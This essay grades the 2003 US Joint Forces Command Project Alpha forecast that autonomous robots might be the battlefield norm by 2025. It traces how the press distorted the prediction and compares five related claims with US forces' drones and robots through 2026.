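# The 2003 US Joint Forces Command forecast that autonomous robots would be the norm on the battlefield by 2025

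## What the 2003 study said and how the press reported it

In the summer of 2003, Project Alpha, a small group of analysts at the US military's Joint Forces Command, suggested that autonomous robots might be the norm on the battlefield by as early as 2025. The group titled its study "Unmanned Effects: Taking the Human Out of the Loop" (hereafter the UFX study, from the group's abbreviation of "unmanned effects"). The idea reached a much wider public in February 2005, when The New York Times quoted the study's team leader, Gordon Johnson, in a long article on robot soldiers.

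The forecast's date has passed, so it can now be graded. This is harder than it looks because people changed the forecast as they repeated it. They dropped hedges and introduced at least two wrong years, so any grade has to start from the original wording.

### Joint Forces Command and Project Alpha

In American military usage, "joint" means involving more than one of the armed services. Joint Forces Command, based in Norfolk, Virginia, grew out of Atlantic Command. In *Joint Concept Development and Experimentation* (2011), the defense analyst Andrew Krepinevich told a House subcommittee that he had proposed the conversion and wanted the new command to lead military "transformation". This was the Pentagon's term at the time for remaking the forces around new technology and new ways of fighting.

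A May 1998 charter put the command in charge of joint experimentation, which meant testing new ways for the services to fight together. The command spent about $102 million on this in fiscal 2003, according to the U.S. Navy's *FY 2005 RDT&E,N Budget Item Justification Sheet* (2004). In October 2002 it also became responsible for coordinating the transformation of all joint forces, according to its *Joint Concept Development and Experimentation Campaign Plan FY2004-2011* (2004).

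Project Alpha was a very small part of this. Maryann Lawlor's *Robotics Concepts Take Shape* (2003), an article in the defense magazine SIGNAL, dated its founding to early 2002. U.S. Joint Forces Command's *Project Alpha* page, archived in October 2002, described it as a "rapid idea analysis group" meant to "scout the future". Teams of three or four people took an idea from industry, universities or the military, studied it for three or four months and wrote a report. The command expected ten to twelve reports a year. By that October the group had finished four, including one on medical planning and one on receivers for detecting surface-to-air missiles. Another covered swarms of cheap uncrewed vehicles that one person could monitor, instead of a whole team controlling one drone.

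The group had no role in buying weapons or managing programs. Its stated objective was to convince Department of Defense agencies "who would benefit" to take up new ideas. So the UFX study was a quick look by a few people whose job included persuasion, and it committed nobody to anything. It was not an official Pentagon projection of what the forces would look like in 2025, although later writers sometimes treated it as one.

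### Remote control, autonomy and the loop

Much of the confusion about the forecast comes from a few terms that journalists and officers use loosely. A human operator steers and fires a remote-controlled machine from a distance. *Toward a Science of Autonomy for Physical Systems* (2016) defines an autonomous system as a machine that, once activated, performs some task or function on its own. This definition is broad enough to include a dishwasher. Under supervised autonomy, the machine carries out the task itself while a human sets limits and can step in. "Uncrewed" means only that nobody is aboard. A drone that a pilot flies by joystick from another continent is uncrewed and remote-controlled, but it may not have any significant autonomy.

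The "loop" is the chain of decisions that ends in an action, usually a shot. A human in the loop must approve each action, while a human on the loop can only watch and veto. When the human is out of the loop, nobody is involved once the machine is launched.

Aegis, the computer system that has defended US Navy ships against missiles and aircraft since the 1980s, shows how these positions work in practice. *In the Loop?*, Peter Singer's 2009 essay for the Brookings Institution, describes its four modes. In Semi-Automatic mode, humans work with the system to judge when and at what to shoot, which puts them in the loop. In Automatic Special mode, they set priorities, such as bombers before fighters, and the computer determines how to carry them out. In Automatic mode, the operators receive the data but the system works without them. In Casualty mode, the computer does whatever it calculates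 will keep the ship from being hit. The crew can override Aegis in every mode, so people remain on the loop even in the last two.

A human's formal role can also differ from their role in practice. In July 1988, the cruiser USS Vincennes had its Aegis system in Semi-Automatic, its least autonomous mode, when it shot down an Iranian airliner and killed all 290 people aboard. The system had marked the plane with a fighter icon. The underlying data pointed to a civilian flight, but none of the 18 sailors and officers on the command crew challenged the computer. Singer concluded that being in the loop had effectively given the crew only a veto, which they were unwilling to use.

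A single machine can also be more autonomous in some jobs than in others. Under the Army's plan for Future Combat Systems, its large modernization program of the 2000s, two soldiers were to jointly supervise ten ground robots. The robots would carry out delegated tasks with growing independence but still need human permission to fire.

### What the study proposed

The fullest public account of the study is the command's press release, *Robotics to Play Major Role in Future Warfighting* (2003). It went online on August 1, the last day of a four-day workshop at Johns Hopkins University in Baltimore. Specialists in robotics and artificial intelligence met there to draft what the command called "a skeletal operational concept" for autonomous machines. Project Alpha was still "in the midst of" the study, so the release describes unfinished work and was written to publicize it.

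In the central sentence, the command reported that the study "suggests" that "by as early as 2025" the presence of integrated, networked autonomous robots in battle "might not be the exception, but, in fact, the norm." "Suggests" and "might" are hedges, and so is "as early as", which makes 2025 the early end of a range whose late end nobody stated. How far these hedges protect the forecast from failure depends on the grading criteria, which the next section sets. The sentence refers only to the robots' presence and gives no figure for their share of the force or of the fighting.

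Elsewhere in the release, the command was more ambitious, describing robots that could replace humans in "many, if not most combat functions" and useful capabilities that would be available before 2025. This is a claim about what machines could do, and it could come true without robots becoming the norm on the battlefield if the technology worked but the services declined to field it.

The study called these machines tactical autonomous combatants, or TACs. Johnson explained that "they'll operate largely autonomously with some limited human supervision." A TAC might work on the ground, in the air, in space or under water, in extreme heat or cold, and in places where chemical, biological or radiological agents would kill people. Johnson limited the idea to the tactical level, meaning individual engagements, and excluded operational and strategic decisions. He also said that humans would still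 have to interact with the machines and guide them, through "adjustable autonomy or supervised autonomy". The study's title refers to taking the human out of the loop, but Johnson's description would have kept most of the humans on the loop, supervising the machines.

Russ Richards, Project Alpha's director, expected some of the robots to look like vehicles or airplanes, others to look like insects, and others to be software with no physical form. He thought that probably none would look human. He also said the military already had weapons that were "pretty autonomous", and named Patriot missile batteries, cruise missiles and the close-in guns that defend ships. If those count as autonomous robots, part of the forecast was already true when the command published it.

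Lawlor's SIGNAL article, three months later, widened the category further. Johnson told her that "combatant" covered everyone on a battlefield, including supply and communications troops, so a truck that drove itself between depots would be a TAC, and so would a reconnaissance aircraft. The team also had in mind ambulances, minesweepers, and machines to screen cars ahead of checkpoints in Iraq. Johnson described an armed machine that could locate a gunman in a city to within one meter and return fire within a fraction of a second. He thought engineers could develop the technology for that at once. In the longer run, he imagined groups of TACs that would receive a broad mission statement and decide among themselves how to fulfill it, within rules of engagement that humans had programmed.

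Johnson also told Lawlor that TACs would not replace humans on the battlefield. This looks like a retreat from the release, which described replacing humans in most combat functions, but the two are consistent if machines take over particular functions while people remain in the force. Johnson's comparison suggests this reading. He cited a workshop participant from DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency, who had likened TACs to the first tanks. Many soldiers in the First World War saw the tank as a substitute for the horse, and an army that used it that way would have wasted it. Still, the release alone would have given readers a more drastic picture than the magazine alone.

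Lawlor's version of the forecast was that autonomous, networked robots "may be the norm rather than the exception by 2025". This wording kept "may" but dropped "as early as", which changed 2025 from the earliest date to a deadline.

### The New York Times article

On February 16, 2005, the newspaper published Tim Weiner's *A New Model Army Soldier Rolls Closer to the Battlefield* (2005). Its boldest sentence had no hedge at all: in under ten years, by the Pentagon's own prediction, robots "will be a major fighting force" that hunts down and kills enemies for the American military. Weiner named no document in which the Pentagon had predicted this. The nearest thing to a source in the article is Johnson, who said: "By 2015, we think we can do many infantry missions." Johnson was describing what robots would be able to do, whereas Weiner's sentence was about what they would be doing, and in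 numbers large enough to matter. (What became of the 2015 date is a matter for the comparison with actual US forces.)

Weiner did not mention Project Alpha, the UFX study or the year 2025, but the ideas in his article clearly trace back to the study. He introduced Johnson as the leader of robotics efforts at the command's research center in Suffolk, Virginia. Johnson again used the phrase "supervised autonomy", this time comparing it to an infantryman who is told what to do if he finds the enemy and then acts for himself under certain controls. The article's opening remarks, about robot soldiers that feel no hunger or fear, closely follow the 2003 release. But the prediction that made Johnson's ideas famous set a date ten years earlier than the study's and was much more definite.

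Weiner also reported considerable evidence against the forecast. Robert Finkelstein, the president of Robotic Technology, a Maryland company, supported the effort but was telling the Pentagon that a robot that "looks, thinks and fights like a soldier" could take until 2035. In a Pentagon-sponsored desert race in March 2004, 15 driverless vehicles set out on a 142-mile course, and all of them crashed or failed within four hours. The military's plans were also modest compared with the headline prediction, since a typical Future Combat Systems unit was to have 2,245 soldiers and 151 robots, or about one robot for every 15 soldiers.

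The dates 2015, 2025 and 2035 belong to different claims. Johnson gave 2015 for supervised machines able to carry out many infantry missions. The study gave 2025 for autonomous robots of any kind, including supply trucks and aircraft, being the norm on the battlefield. Finkelstein gave 2035 for something close to an android, which Richards had told readers in 2003 not to expect.

The article also did not clearly distinguish remote control from autonomy. Weiner wrote that an armed version of a bomb-disposal robot would reach Baghdad by April 2005, and called it the first such "thinking machine" to serve in the infantry's front line. In the same sentence he noted that a soldier with a laptop would control it, which makes it a remote-controlled gun by the definitions above.

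### Wrong years and stronger words

The earliest error is in the release itself. In the opening paragraph, the command wrote that autonomous robots in battle "might not be just a notion, but a norm" as early as 2005. The sentence about 2025 comes four paragraphs later. *Robots on the Battlefield* (2003), a post on the blog Robotic Nation, quoted both sentences on August 8, a week after the release appeared, so both years were there from the start. The earlier year is almost certainly a typing slip. It would have left the military less than two and a half years to make such robots the norm, while the release elsewhere describes capabilities due before 2025, and Lawlor printed the year as 2025.

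Other changes were matters of emphasis. Gizmodo's *Robot armies by the year 2025?*, a short item published in the weeks after the film *Terminator 3* came out, said Project Alpha's task was to figure out how the US military could develop "armies of autonomous robots" by 2025. This presented a suggestion from an idea group as a development project with a deadline.

Singer's 2009 essay contains different mistakes. He wrote that Joint Forces Command drew up the report in 2005 and that it suggested autonomous robots "will be the norm within 20years". That still gives a target of 2025, but the study was from 2003 and used "might" rather than "will". He gave no source for the date, which may have come from the year of the Times article or the slip in the release. Singer also called the command "the Army's", though it belonged to no single service. His quotation from Johnson about gunmen in Baghdad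 matches two separate passages of Lawlor's article, run together as if they were one continuous statement.

Some later accounts say the study predicted that robots would be the "mainstay" of US combat forces. That word does not appear in the release or the SIGNAL article, and Weiner did not use it. It makes the claim much stronger than the original, since robots could be a normal sight on the battlefield without doing most of the fighting.

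Reading the report, number 03-10, is the obvious way to settle such questions, but copies are hard to find. In July 2014 a reference librarian at the U.S. Naval War College looked for it at a reader's request and could not find it in the Defense Technical Information Center, the Pentagon's archive of technical reports. By then the command's website had stopped working because the Pentagon had shut the command down. Searches by title and by number in December 2026 also found no copy.

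Any grade therefore rests on the public summaries, chiefly the release. Lawlor referred to the report by its title in November 2003, and her wording suggests that the 2025 date carried over from the workshop into the finished report. But her sentence closely matches one in the release and may have been taken from it, so it is weak evidence of what the report contained. If Project Alpha ever defined "norm" or put a probability on "might", it did so in a document that nobody has been able to produce.

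## What would count as the forecast coming true

Without the report, a grader has to define the forecast's terms. A narrow definition would require machines to take over most of the fighting, while self-driving supply trucks might satisfy a broad one.

### Five claims with deadlines

Later accounts tend to merge statements that had different speakers and dates. In order of deadline, they are:

1. Congress, October 2000: by 2010, one-third of the aircraft in the operational deep-strike force, which attacks far behind enemy lines, will be uncrewed.
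2. Congress, October 2000: by 2015, one-third of operational ground combat vehicles will be uncrewed.
3. Gordon Johnson, February 2005: by 2015, robots working under supervised autonomy will be able to do many infantry missions.
4. The New York Times, February 2005: in less than a decade, robots will be a major fighting force in the US military, hunting and killing enemies.
5. The UFX study, August 2003: by as early as 2025, autonomous, networked robots might be the norm on the battlefield.

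Congress was setting targets rather than making forecasts. Weiner wrote that it had "ordered" the change within a decade, but the statute, as quoted in O'Rourke's *Unmanned Vehicles for U.S. Naval Forces* (2006), makes the one-third shares "a goal of the Armed Forces" and allows 15 years for ground vehicles. It also specifies "unmanned, remotely controlled technology", so neither goal required any autonomy. The senator behind the goals was John Warner, who chaired the Armed Services Committee. According to *Senators Love Robots* (2006), a short article on Military.com, nobody expected the military to reach Warner's figure, and the point was to get attention. Missing the goals would therefore be weak evidence about anyone's foresight. They belong on the list because Weiner used them to show where the military was heading, and because they are the only claims with a number.

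In 2002 the National Academies described even that numerical goal differently, as at least one in three "future Army systems". That phrase could include far more than vehicles and would leave out everything the Army already owned.

Some bolder statements had no deadline, so nobody can grade them. For example, Richards told Lawlor that all countries would eventually have TACs as "a significant proportion of their forces".

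### How much autonomy

A drone flown by joystick would count toward Congress's aircraft goal. It would probably count for Weiner too, since he wrote that robot soldiers would be remote-controlled "in the beginning". Johnson's claim requires supervised autonomy. The study's claim is about "autonomous robots", so it depends the most on how that term is defined.

Countries have not agreed on a definition of a lethal autonomous weapon (Congressional Research Service, 2026). For US forces, the obvious candidate is the definition in *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), the Department of Defense directive that governs these weapons. The directive classes a weapon as autonomous if, once activated, it can "select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator." A semi-autonomous weapon can engage only targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected.

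This is reasonably precise, and the military uses it. But the Pentagon first issued the directive in 2012, nine years after the study, so Johnson cannot have had it in mind. It also covers only weapons, while the study's TACs included supply trucks and unarmed reconnaissance aircraft. The wording may change, because in June 2026 the White House told the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days. A grader should use one version throughout, preferably the 2023 text, which was in force when the forecast fell due.

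The alternative is Johnson's own description of machines that work "largely autonomously" under limited supervision. This is what the forecaster meant, but "largely" is vague. For example, a machine might navigate, search and track a target by itself, then wait for a human to approve the shot. Johnson could fairly have called it largely autonomous, although it is semi-autonomous under the Pentagon's definition.

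Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul, They Need an Update* discusses the Altius, a drone from the American company Anduril that can carry out an entire mission without help. In a 2023 interview, however, Anduril's chief executive said that an operator still had to make the final decision to attack. The Altius could therefore be an autonomous weapon, but its operators reportedly use it as a semi-autonomous one. Early versions of the Switchblade 600, a drone that explodes on its target, were mainly remote-controlled under any sensible definition, because operators piloted them for most of the flight and gave up control only for the final dive.

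### Weapons that were already autonomous in 2003

Richards called Patriot batteries, ships' close-in guns and cruise missiles "pretty autonomous", but they are not equally autonomous. *Principles for the Combat Employment of Weapon Systems with Autonomous Functionalities* (2021), from the Washington think tank CNAS, sorts American weapons by the Pentagon's definitions. Patriot, which the Army has had since the 1980s, is a supervised autonomous weapon because it can select and engage incoming aircraft and missiles by itself while its operators watch and can override it. The close-in guns belong in the same class when their crews set them to fire automatically. A cruise missile aimed at a target that a human has chosen is only semi-autonomous, however sophisticated its navigation.

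Some older weapons had even less supervision. CAPTOR, a deep-water mine that the Navy fielded in 1979, was designed to listen for submarines and release a torpedo at a hostile one with no further human involvement. The Tomahawk Anti-Ship Missile of the early 1980s would begin its own radar search if it found no ship at the expected location. During the invasion of Iraq, a few months before the command's release, US forces dropped the CBU-105, a bomb that scatters 40 small munitions that each pick out an armored vehicle to attack. The Pentagon considers the bomb semi-autonomous because a human chooses the group of vehicles.

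If Patriot counts, supervised autonomy was already normal in American air defense in 2003, and to that extent the forecast had already come true. But Richards seems to have mentioned these weapons only as evidence that the services had begun handing human functions to robots. In the command's release, the remark comes just after a complaint that military culture would resist doing so. It seems fairest to exclude the kinds of air defenses, missiles, mines and torpedoes that existed before August 2003, along with their upgrades.

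One-way attack drones are harder to classify because they closely resemble cruise missiles. They should count if they pass the test for autonomy, because excluding them would remove one of the main ways the forecast might have come true.

Patriot also has a crew of soldiers, and Aegis is installed on a crewed warship, so a weapon can be autonomous and still have people around it. Because the study was about replacing people, a machine should at least have nobody aboard to count as a robot.

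### Trucks and software

Johnson included vehicles that deliver supplies by themselves, so a generous grader has to accept them. But people who read in the release that robots might take over "many, if not most combat functions" would have felt misled if the forecast had come true through self-driving trucks. A stricter grader can therefore reasonably require machines that attack or scout.

Software is harder to count, and Richards expected some robots to be "software intelligent agents or cyberbots". In *Defining Autonomy*, Kateryna Bondar and Matt Mande of the Center for Strategic and International Studies argue that software which selects targets and directs weapons should itself count as an autonomous weapon, because regulation will otherwise cover the drone and miss the program that commands it. That is a good reason for regulators to include software, but it doesn't help anyone count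 robots. A program running on a thousand laptops could be one robot or a thousand, and much military software only makes recommendations to people. Even a lenient grader should accept only software that directs machines in the field without a human giving each order.

### The norm of what?

Whether robots count as the norm depends on whether the measure is their share of the force or the share of units that have them. Under Future Combat Systems, the Army program that Weiner described, a typical unit was to have 2,245 soldiers and 151 robots. Robots would have been about 6% of that total, and so the exception by headcount, even if every unit had received them.

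The release gives some support for counting units, since it refers to the "presence" of robots on the battlefield. Counting is simpler but can mislead. *Military Robots and the Laws of War* (Singer 2009) reported that US forces had 150 ground robots in Iraq at the end of 2004 and about 12,000 at the end of 2008. This eightyfold increase is almost no evidence of autonomy, because the PackBot, one of the main models, typically disposed of bombs by remote control. A simple count would also treat the 42-pound PackBot as equal to a tank, so bomb-disposal robots should not count toward Congress's goal for ground combat vehicles.

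Strikes are a better measure of who or what does the fighting. In Ukraine, according to Bondar and Mande, drones carry out roughly 80% of strike missions on both sides, so uncrewed systems are clearly the norm there by this measure. But most of these drones depend on a constant link to an operator, and a mission with a single small attack drone can take three to six people. A grader who looked only at the share of strikes would give the forecast credit for autonomy that mostly isn't there. (The release does not say whose battlefield it means. Project Alpha was advising the Pentagon, so US forces are the natural test, and Ukraine is evidence only about the technology.)

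The share of combat tasks performed by autonomous robots would be the measure closest to the release's language about replacing humans in combat functions, but there is no standard list of combat tasks to count. Strikes and reconnaissance missions are a workable substitute.

### Capability or use

Johnson's claim is about capability, so it could be true even if the Army never took such a robot to war. But a demonstration can be very easy. Weiner described a prototype at a Navy research center in San Diego, about four feet high with a gun for a right arm, that aimed and fired at a Pepsi can. Bart Everett, the center's technical director for robotics, called it the first robot he knew of "that can find targets and shoot them." If shooting a can in a workshop counted as an infantry mission, Johnson's claim would have been partly true ten years early. A fair test needs at least an outdoor setting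 and several different missions.

The other four claims are about use or fielding, so a successful prototype would not satisfy any of them. Congress wanted uncrewed vehicles in the operational fleet, Weiner wrote of robots killing enemies, and the study described robots present in battle.

### Scoring the word "might"

Forecasters often grade probabilities with the Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950. It is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not, so a lower score is better.

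Suppose the study's claim about 2025 is false. If "might" meant a 30% chance, the forecast's score is (0.3 − 0)² = 0.09, where lower is better. If it meant 90%, the score is (0.9 − 0)² = 0.81. Somebody who knew nothing and answered 50% would get 0.25, so the same sentence could score much better or much worse than a guess.

The calculation requires a probability, and the command published none. "Might" could mean almost any probability, and a group whose job was partly to persuade had reason to publicize possibilities it thought fairly unlikely. A grader who fills in a number is scoring their own guess about what Project Alpha believed. Even a stated probability would have given only one score, which is weak evidence of a forecaster's skill, because an event with a 30% chance should still happen about three times in ten.

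"As early as 2025" creates a similar problem because it sets no latest date, so a defender of the forecast could say indefinitely that the robots were still on their way. The practical solution is to remove the hedges, grade the remaining statement as true or false, and then consider separately how much allowance to make for the hedges.

### The strict and lenient readings

On the strict reading, each claim means roughly what an ordinary reader would have understood at the time, while the lenient reading is about as generous as the wording allows. Anyone who sets criteria in 2026 already has some idea of how things turned out and could choose a definition that gives the verdict they want. Grading each claim both ways makes this harder.

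The strict and lenient readings both count only US forces' machines with nobody aboard, and exclude the older kinds of weapon described above. The strict deadline is the end of the year named in each claim, except for the newspaper's claim, where it is February 16, 2015. The lenient deadline is a year later. The numerical thresholds for the last three claims are judgment calls, because those claims give no figures for "many", "major" and "norm".

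| Claim | Strict reading | Lenient reading |
|---|---|---|
| 1. A third of deep-strike aircraft (2010) | One-third of the fleet is uncrewed, counting only aircraft built for deep strike | Any armed uncrewed aircraft counts toward the third |
| 2. A third of ground combat vehicles (2015) | One-third of the fleet is uncrewed, counting only vehicles that do the work of tanks and armored troop carriers | Any uncrewed ground vehicle with a mounted weapon counts toward the third |
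| 3. Many infantry missions possible (2015) | Robots can do at least three kinds of infantry mission in realistic trials against an opposing force, with humans only supervising | Robots have done at least three kinds in outdoor demonstrations, and a human may approve each shot |
| 4. A major fighting force (under a decade from 2005) | Armed robots, including remote-controlled ones, carry out at least a quarter of US attacks on the ground and a quarter of those from the air | Armed uncrewed systems, including remote-controlled drones, carry out at least a quarter of air strikes in one US campaign over a year |
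| 5. Autonomous robots the norm (2025) | Networked machines carry out more than half of US strikes and reconnaissance missions in combat, with no operator steering them or approving each shot | More than half of US units sent into combat regularly use machines that do their main task themselves; supply trucks and software that directs machines count, and a human may approve each shot |

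## The claims compared with US forces from 2010 to 2026

All five claims are false on the strict reading. On the lenient reading, only the newspaper's claim is clearly true, because of remote-controlled drones rather than autonomous ones.

| Claim | Strict reading | Lenient reading |
|---|---|---|
| 1. A third of deep-strike aircraft uncrewed (2010) | False | Depends on which crewed aircraft count |
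| 2. A third of ground combat vehicles uncrewed (2015) | False | False |
| 3. Many infantry missions possible (2015) | False | Borderline |
| 4. A major fighting force (under a decade from 2005) | False | True |
| 5. Autonomous robots the norm (2025) | False | Probably false |

The lenient deadline for the last claim is December 31, 2026, but a few more weeks of deliveries are very unlikely to change the grade.

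### Deep-strike aircraft

In 2010 no US service had an operational uncrewed aircraft built for deep strike. The Pentagon had been developing one under the Joint Unmanned Combat Air Systems program, but ended the program in 2006. The Navy continued with the X-47B, which first flew in February 2011 and never got beyond demonstrations. Knight Ridder's *In Afghanistan, Iraq, robots save American lives*, a 2006 newspaper article, reported a new Pentagon plan under which 45% of the Air Force's future long-range bombers would be able to fly without a crew, though the plan gave no date.

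Under the lenient reading, armed Predators and Reapers also count. These are propeller-driven drones that crews on the ground fly by remote control. By the end of 2011, the Air Force had well over 100 of these drones and about 160 heavy bombers. If the deep-strike force consisted only of those aircraft, more than a third of it was uncrewed. But fighters such as the F-15E and F-16 also attack far behind enemy lines, and the services had more than a thousand of them, which brings the share far below a third. A Predator is also slow and easy to shoot down, so it would have been a poor choice for most of the missions Congress had in mind.

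In early 2012 the Congressional Research Service put uncrewed aircraft at 31% of US military aircraft of all types, up from 5% in 2005. Most of the uncrewed aircraft were Ravens, small unarmed drones that a soldier launches by hand.

### Future Combat Systems and ground vehicles

The ground goal depended heavily on Future Combat Systems. Its planned robots ranged from small machines for searching buildings to the MULE, a driverless vehicle with one version to carry supplies and another to carry weapons. In 2006, according to Knight Ridder, the Army was still supposed to make a third of its ground combat vehicles uncrewed by 2015.

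By 2009 the projected cost of the whole program had reached about $160 billion. Defense Secretary Robert Gates cancelled it that year, after the Army had spent roughly $18 billion. The Army kept working on some of the robots but dropped the last version of the MULE in 2011.

The Army's next attempt was the Robotic Combat Vehicle, a scout and escort for crewed fighting vehicles. The Army hoped one operator could control several. It wanted three sizes but cut this to one for lack of money. It chose a design by Textron in March 2025 and paused the program two months later, judging it too expensive and too focused on hardware, according to *The Road Ahead Is Unmanned* (Luber and Navas, 2025), a study from Harvard's Belfer Center. The vehicles had done well in exercises, but none had reached production or an operational unit.

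A decade after the deadline, the Army was still testing prototypes of the kind of vehicle that Congress wanted to make up a third of the fleet. The Marine Corps was further along with ROGUE Fires, an uncrewed truck that carries anti-ship missiles. Luber and Navas call it one of the only autonomous vehicle contracts in production in the Department of Defense. It came much too late to affect the grade for the 2015 claim, which is false even if any ground robot with a gun counts.

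### Bomb-disposal robots and SWORDS

The number of ground robots did grow very quickly. According to Singer, US forces had none in Iraq at the time of the invasion, 2,400 by the end of 2005, and about five times as many three years later. An Army colonel also gave Knight Ridder the figure of 2,400 but called them "combat robots", which makes them sound more warlike than they were.

Most of the robots helped find and destroy roadside bombs. At the height of the insurgency in 2006, insurgents made nearly 2,000 attacks with these bombs a month, and a bomb-disposal team might answer more than 600 calls in one tour. The team would drive a robot up to the suspected bomb, look at it through the robot's camera and use the robot's claw to take it apart. Operators steered most of these machines by radio or through a long wire, an arrangement known as a "robot-on-a-rope", although the PackBot could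 drive itself back to where it started.

SWORDS, the armed robot in Weiner's article, was the exception. It was a Talon, another bomb-disposal robot, with a gun mount in place of the arm, which soldiers could fit with a rifle, machine gun, grenade launcher or rocket launcher. The Army sent three to Iraq in 2007, two years later than Weiner had expected, and after another year they had reportedly not fired a shot in combat. Singer describes SWORDS as having even less intelligence of its own than the PackBot. An operator did all the driving, aiming and shooting, watching through the robot's five cameras.

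### Infantry missions

Johnson's claim was about capability, so the small number of armed robots does not count against it. But the strict reading requires three kinds of mission with humans only supervising, which rules out the remote-controlled SWORDS. Luber and Navas found that even in 2025, scouting and combat robots typically needed a mix of autonomy and remote control. For example, a robot might drive itself to a vantage point, where a human would take over its sensor or weapon. That is progress toward what Johnson described, but it still does not meet the strict reading, and it came ten years late.

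On the lenient reading, outdoor demonstrations are enough, and two cases fairly clearly qualify. From 2010, a robotic vehicle called MDARS patrolled a nuclear site in Nevada by itself and alerted an operator when it detected something. In 2012, US infantry in Afghanistan tried out a Lockheed Martin vehicle that could follow them with their supplies. Scouting is the best candidate for a third, because a Raven could fly a programmed route with nobody steering. However, a soldier had to watch the video and notice the enemy, which is most of a scout's work. None of these missions involved attacking anyone, so even if all three count, they give little support to Johnson's view of where infantry combat was going.

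In 2006, the manager of the Pentagon's Joint Robotics Program told Knight Ridder that "the goal is a fully autonomous system by 2020." This is compatible with Johnson's promise of supervised autonomy by 2015, because full autonomy is more demanding. Robotics experts at a conference at the time thought that even the 2020 goal would be extremely difficult to meet.

### A major fighting force

On the strict reading, the newspaper's claim is wrong because armed robots would have had to carry out a quarter of US attacks in ground combat by February 2015, and they carried out almost none.

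The air war in Afghanistan was very different. According to Air Force data that Reuters published in April 2016, drones released about 56% of the weapons that the Air Force used there in 2015, up from 5% in 2011. A strike can involve several weapons, so this is not exactly the share of strikes, but it is far above the lenient threshold of a quarter. The year also ended just before the lenient deadline of February 16, 2016. (The CIA's campaign in Pakistan relied on drones even more, but Weiner was writing about the military.)

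The drones' share rose partly because crewed aircraft dropped far fewer bombs as the United States withdrew its troops, which makes this success less impressive. Each drone also had a pilot and a sensor operator on the ground, and a human decided when to fire. The claim still deserves its grade because it covers remote-controlled drones, but it was right about uncrewed weapons, not about autonomous robots.

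### What the services had received by 2026

Replicator was the Pentagon's first large effort to buy autonomous weapons in quantity. Deputy Secretary of Defense Kathleen Hicks announced it in August 2023, aiming to field several thousand cheap, expendable machines within 24 months. Bajak (2023), in *Pentagon's 'Replicator' gambit may speed decisions on lethal autonomy*, found that the funding was uncertain and the details vague. By August 2025 the services had reportedly received hundreds of machines instead of thousands. The Switchblade 600, one of the first machines the Pentagon chose, was mainly remote-controlled in its early versions.

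The organization behind Replicator became the Defense Autonomy Warfare Group in 2025 and later a joint task force, according to Vincent's *U.S. military debuts new Task Force Easy* (2026).

The Drone Dominance Program is much larger. The Pentagon wants it to supply more than 200,000 small drones by 2027, most of them one-way attack drones, which explode on their targets. The program chooses suppliers through competitions called Gauntlets. Harper (2026), in *Pentagon unveils top performers in latest 'Gauntlet' for Drone Dominance Program*, reported orders for about 30,000 drones after the first competition and plans to buy about 60,000 more after the second.

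Deliveries have been slower. The program's tracking website showed 22,320 drones ordered and 13,440 delivered by August 25, 2026, as Roblin reported in *Component Shortages Slow FPV Deliveries From Drone Dominance Gauntlet 1 Winners* (2026). All 11 suppliers were supposed to have finished by then, but only three had. Three suppliers, including one that had finished, were still waiting for the Pentagon to inspect their drones. Roblin attributed the delays to a shortage of motors, batteries, chips and other parts from outside China, since the law forbids the military to use Chinese ones.

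Harper reported in *Joint Chiefs chairman says U.S. forces must prepare to be 'hunted'* (2026) that General Dan Caine, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, put the size of the joint force at 2.8 million people. The August deliveries therefore amount to about one drone for every 200 people. These are first-person-view drones, which a pilot normally flies by watching video from the nose. In the second Gauntlet, all 11 models that took the long-distance test reached 15 kilometers, whereas only 24% had reached 10 kilometers in the first. This large improvement in range is useful to a commander but doesn't make the drones autonomous.

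The Air Force's Collaborative Combat Aircraft come closer to what Johnson imagined. They are uncrewed jets that accompany crewed fighters and take instructions from them. *US Air Force F-22 pilot controls unmanned FQ-44 in flight* (Stassis, October 2026) describes a fighter pilot giving one of them "high-level directives" from the air. The pilot gave orders and the aircraft flew itself, which is supervised autonomy.

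The Air Force awarded production contracts to General Atomics and Anduril in June 2026, as D'Urso reported in *U.S. Air Force Awards CCA Production Contracts* (2026). In September the secretary of the Air Force, Troy Meink, said he expected at least 500 autonomous aircraft in service by 2032. Stassis (2026), in *General Atomics delivers FQ-42 Vengeance to Nevada air base*, reported that an aircraft delivered that month would be used for testing and evaluation. General Atomics was paying for production itself while it waited for government funding. On December 2, Singsit (2026), in *YFQ-42 CCA launches AIM-120 from internal bay*, reported a test launch of a missile. So the aircraft that best fit the forecast had not yet been used in combat a year after the forecast's 2025 date.

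Supply trucks provide little support for the forecast either, although Johnson counted them. Luber and Navas describe a project to fit 41 Army trucks with self-driving equipment. Two companies were still building prototypes for it in July 2025. The Army had received 16 robotic "mules" to carry an infantry squad's equipment, and its next family of trucks, due from 2028, would not be fully autonomous.

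The largest recent deliveries went to Central Command, which is responsible for the Middle East. The headline of Seapower Magazine's *DRPM-UxS Delivers Over 25,000 Autonomous and C-UAS Systems to CENTCOM AOR* (2026), a reprint of a Pentagon release, gives an exaggerated impression, because more than 24,000 of the systems were for stopping enemy drones. The rest were just over 1,300 one-way attack drones and just over 100 uncrewed boats and submarines. The Pentagon did not break down the 24,000 by type. Some may be robots, because the task force that supplies them also buys interceptor drones, but others may be jammers or gunsights.

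In June 2026 a Corsair, an autonomous vessel built by Saronic, found and picked up two Army helicopter pilots who had crashed near Oman. Project Alpha had foreseen a similar role for robots, including ambulances among its TACs. Caine gave much of the credit to the people on watch who managed the network of uncrewed vessels, so this too was supervised autonomy.

### The war with Iran

The US military announced its first one-way attack drone squadron in the Middle East in December 2025, weeks before the strict deadline, and the squadron had not yet fought. Simkins (2026), in *US confirms first combat use of LUCAS one-way attack drone*, dates the drone's first combat use to February 28, 2026, the opening day of the war with Iran. LUCAS is a copy of Iran's Shahed drone and costs about $35,000. On July 12, US forces used uncrewed attack boats for the first time, against Iranian port facilities.

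Simkins calls LUCAS autonomous, and it can presumably reach a target without a pilot. But the operation mainly targeted command centers, air defenses, launch sites and airfields, and planners could have assigned most of these targets before launch. That would make LUCAS semi-autonomous, like a cruise missile, so it would count on the lenient reading but would not support claims that machines pick their own targets. The boats are harder to classify because it is unclear whether operators steered them. Central Command did not specify their type or how many it used, according to Egypt Independent's *US uses one-way attack sea drones for first time in Iran strikes* (2026), a reprint of a CNN report.

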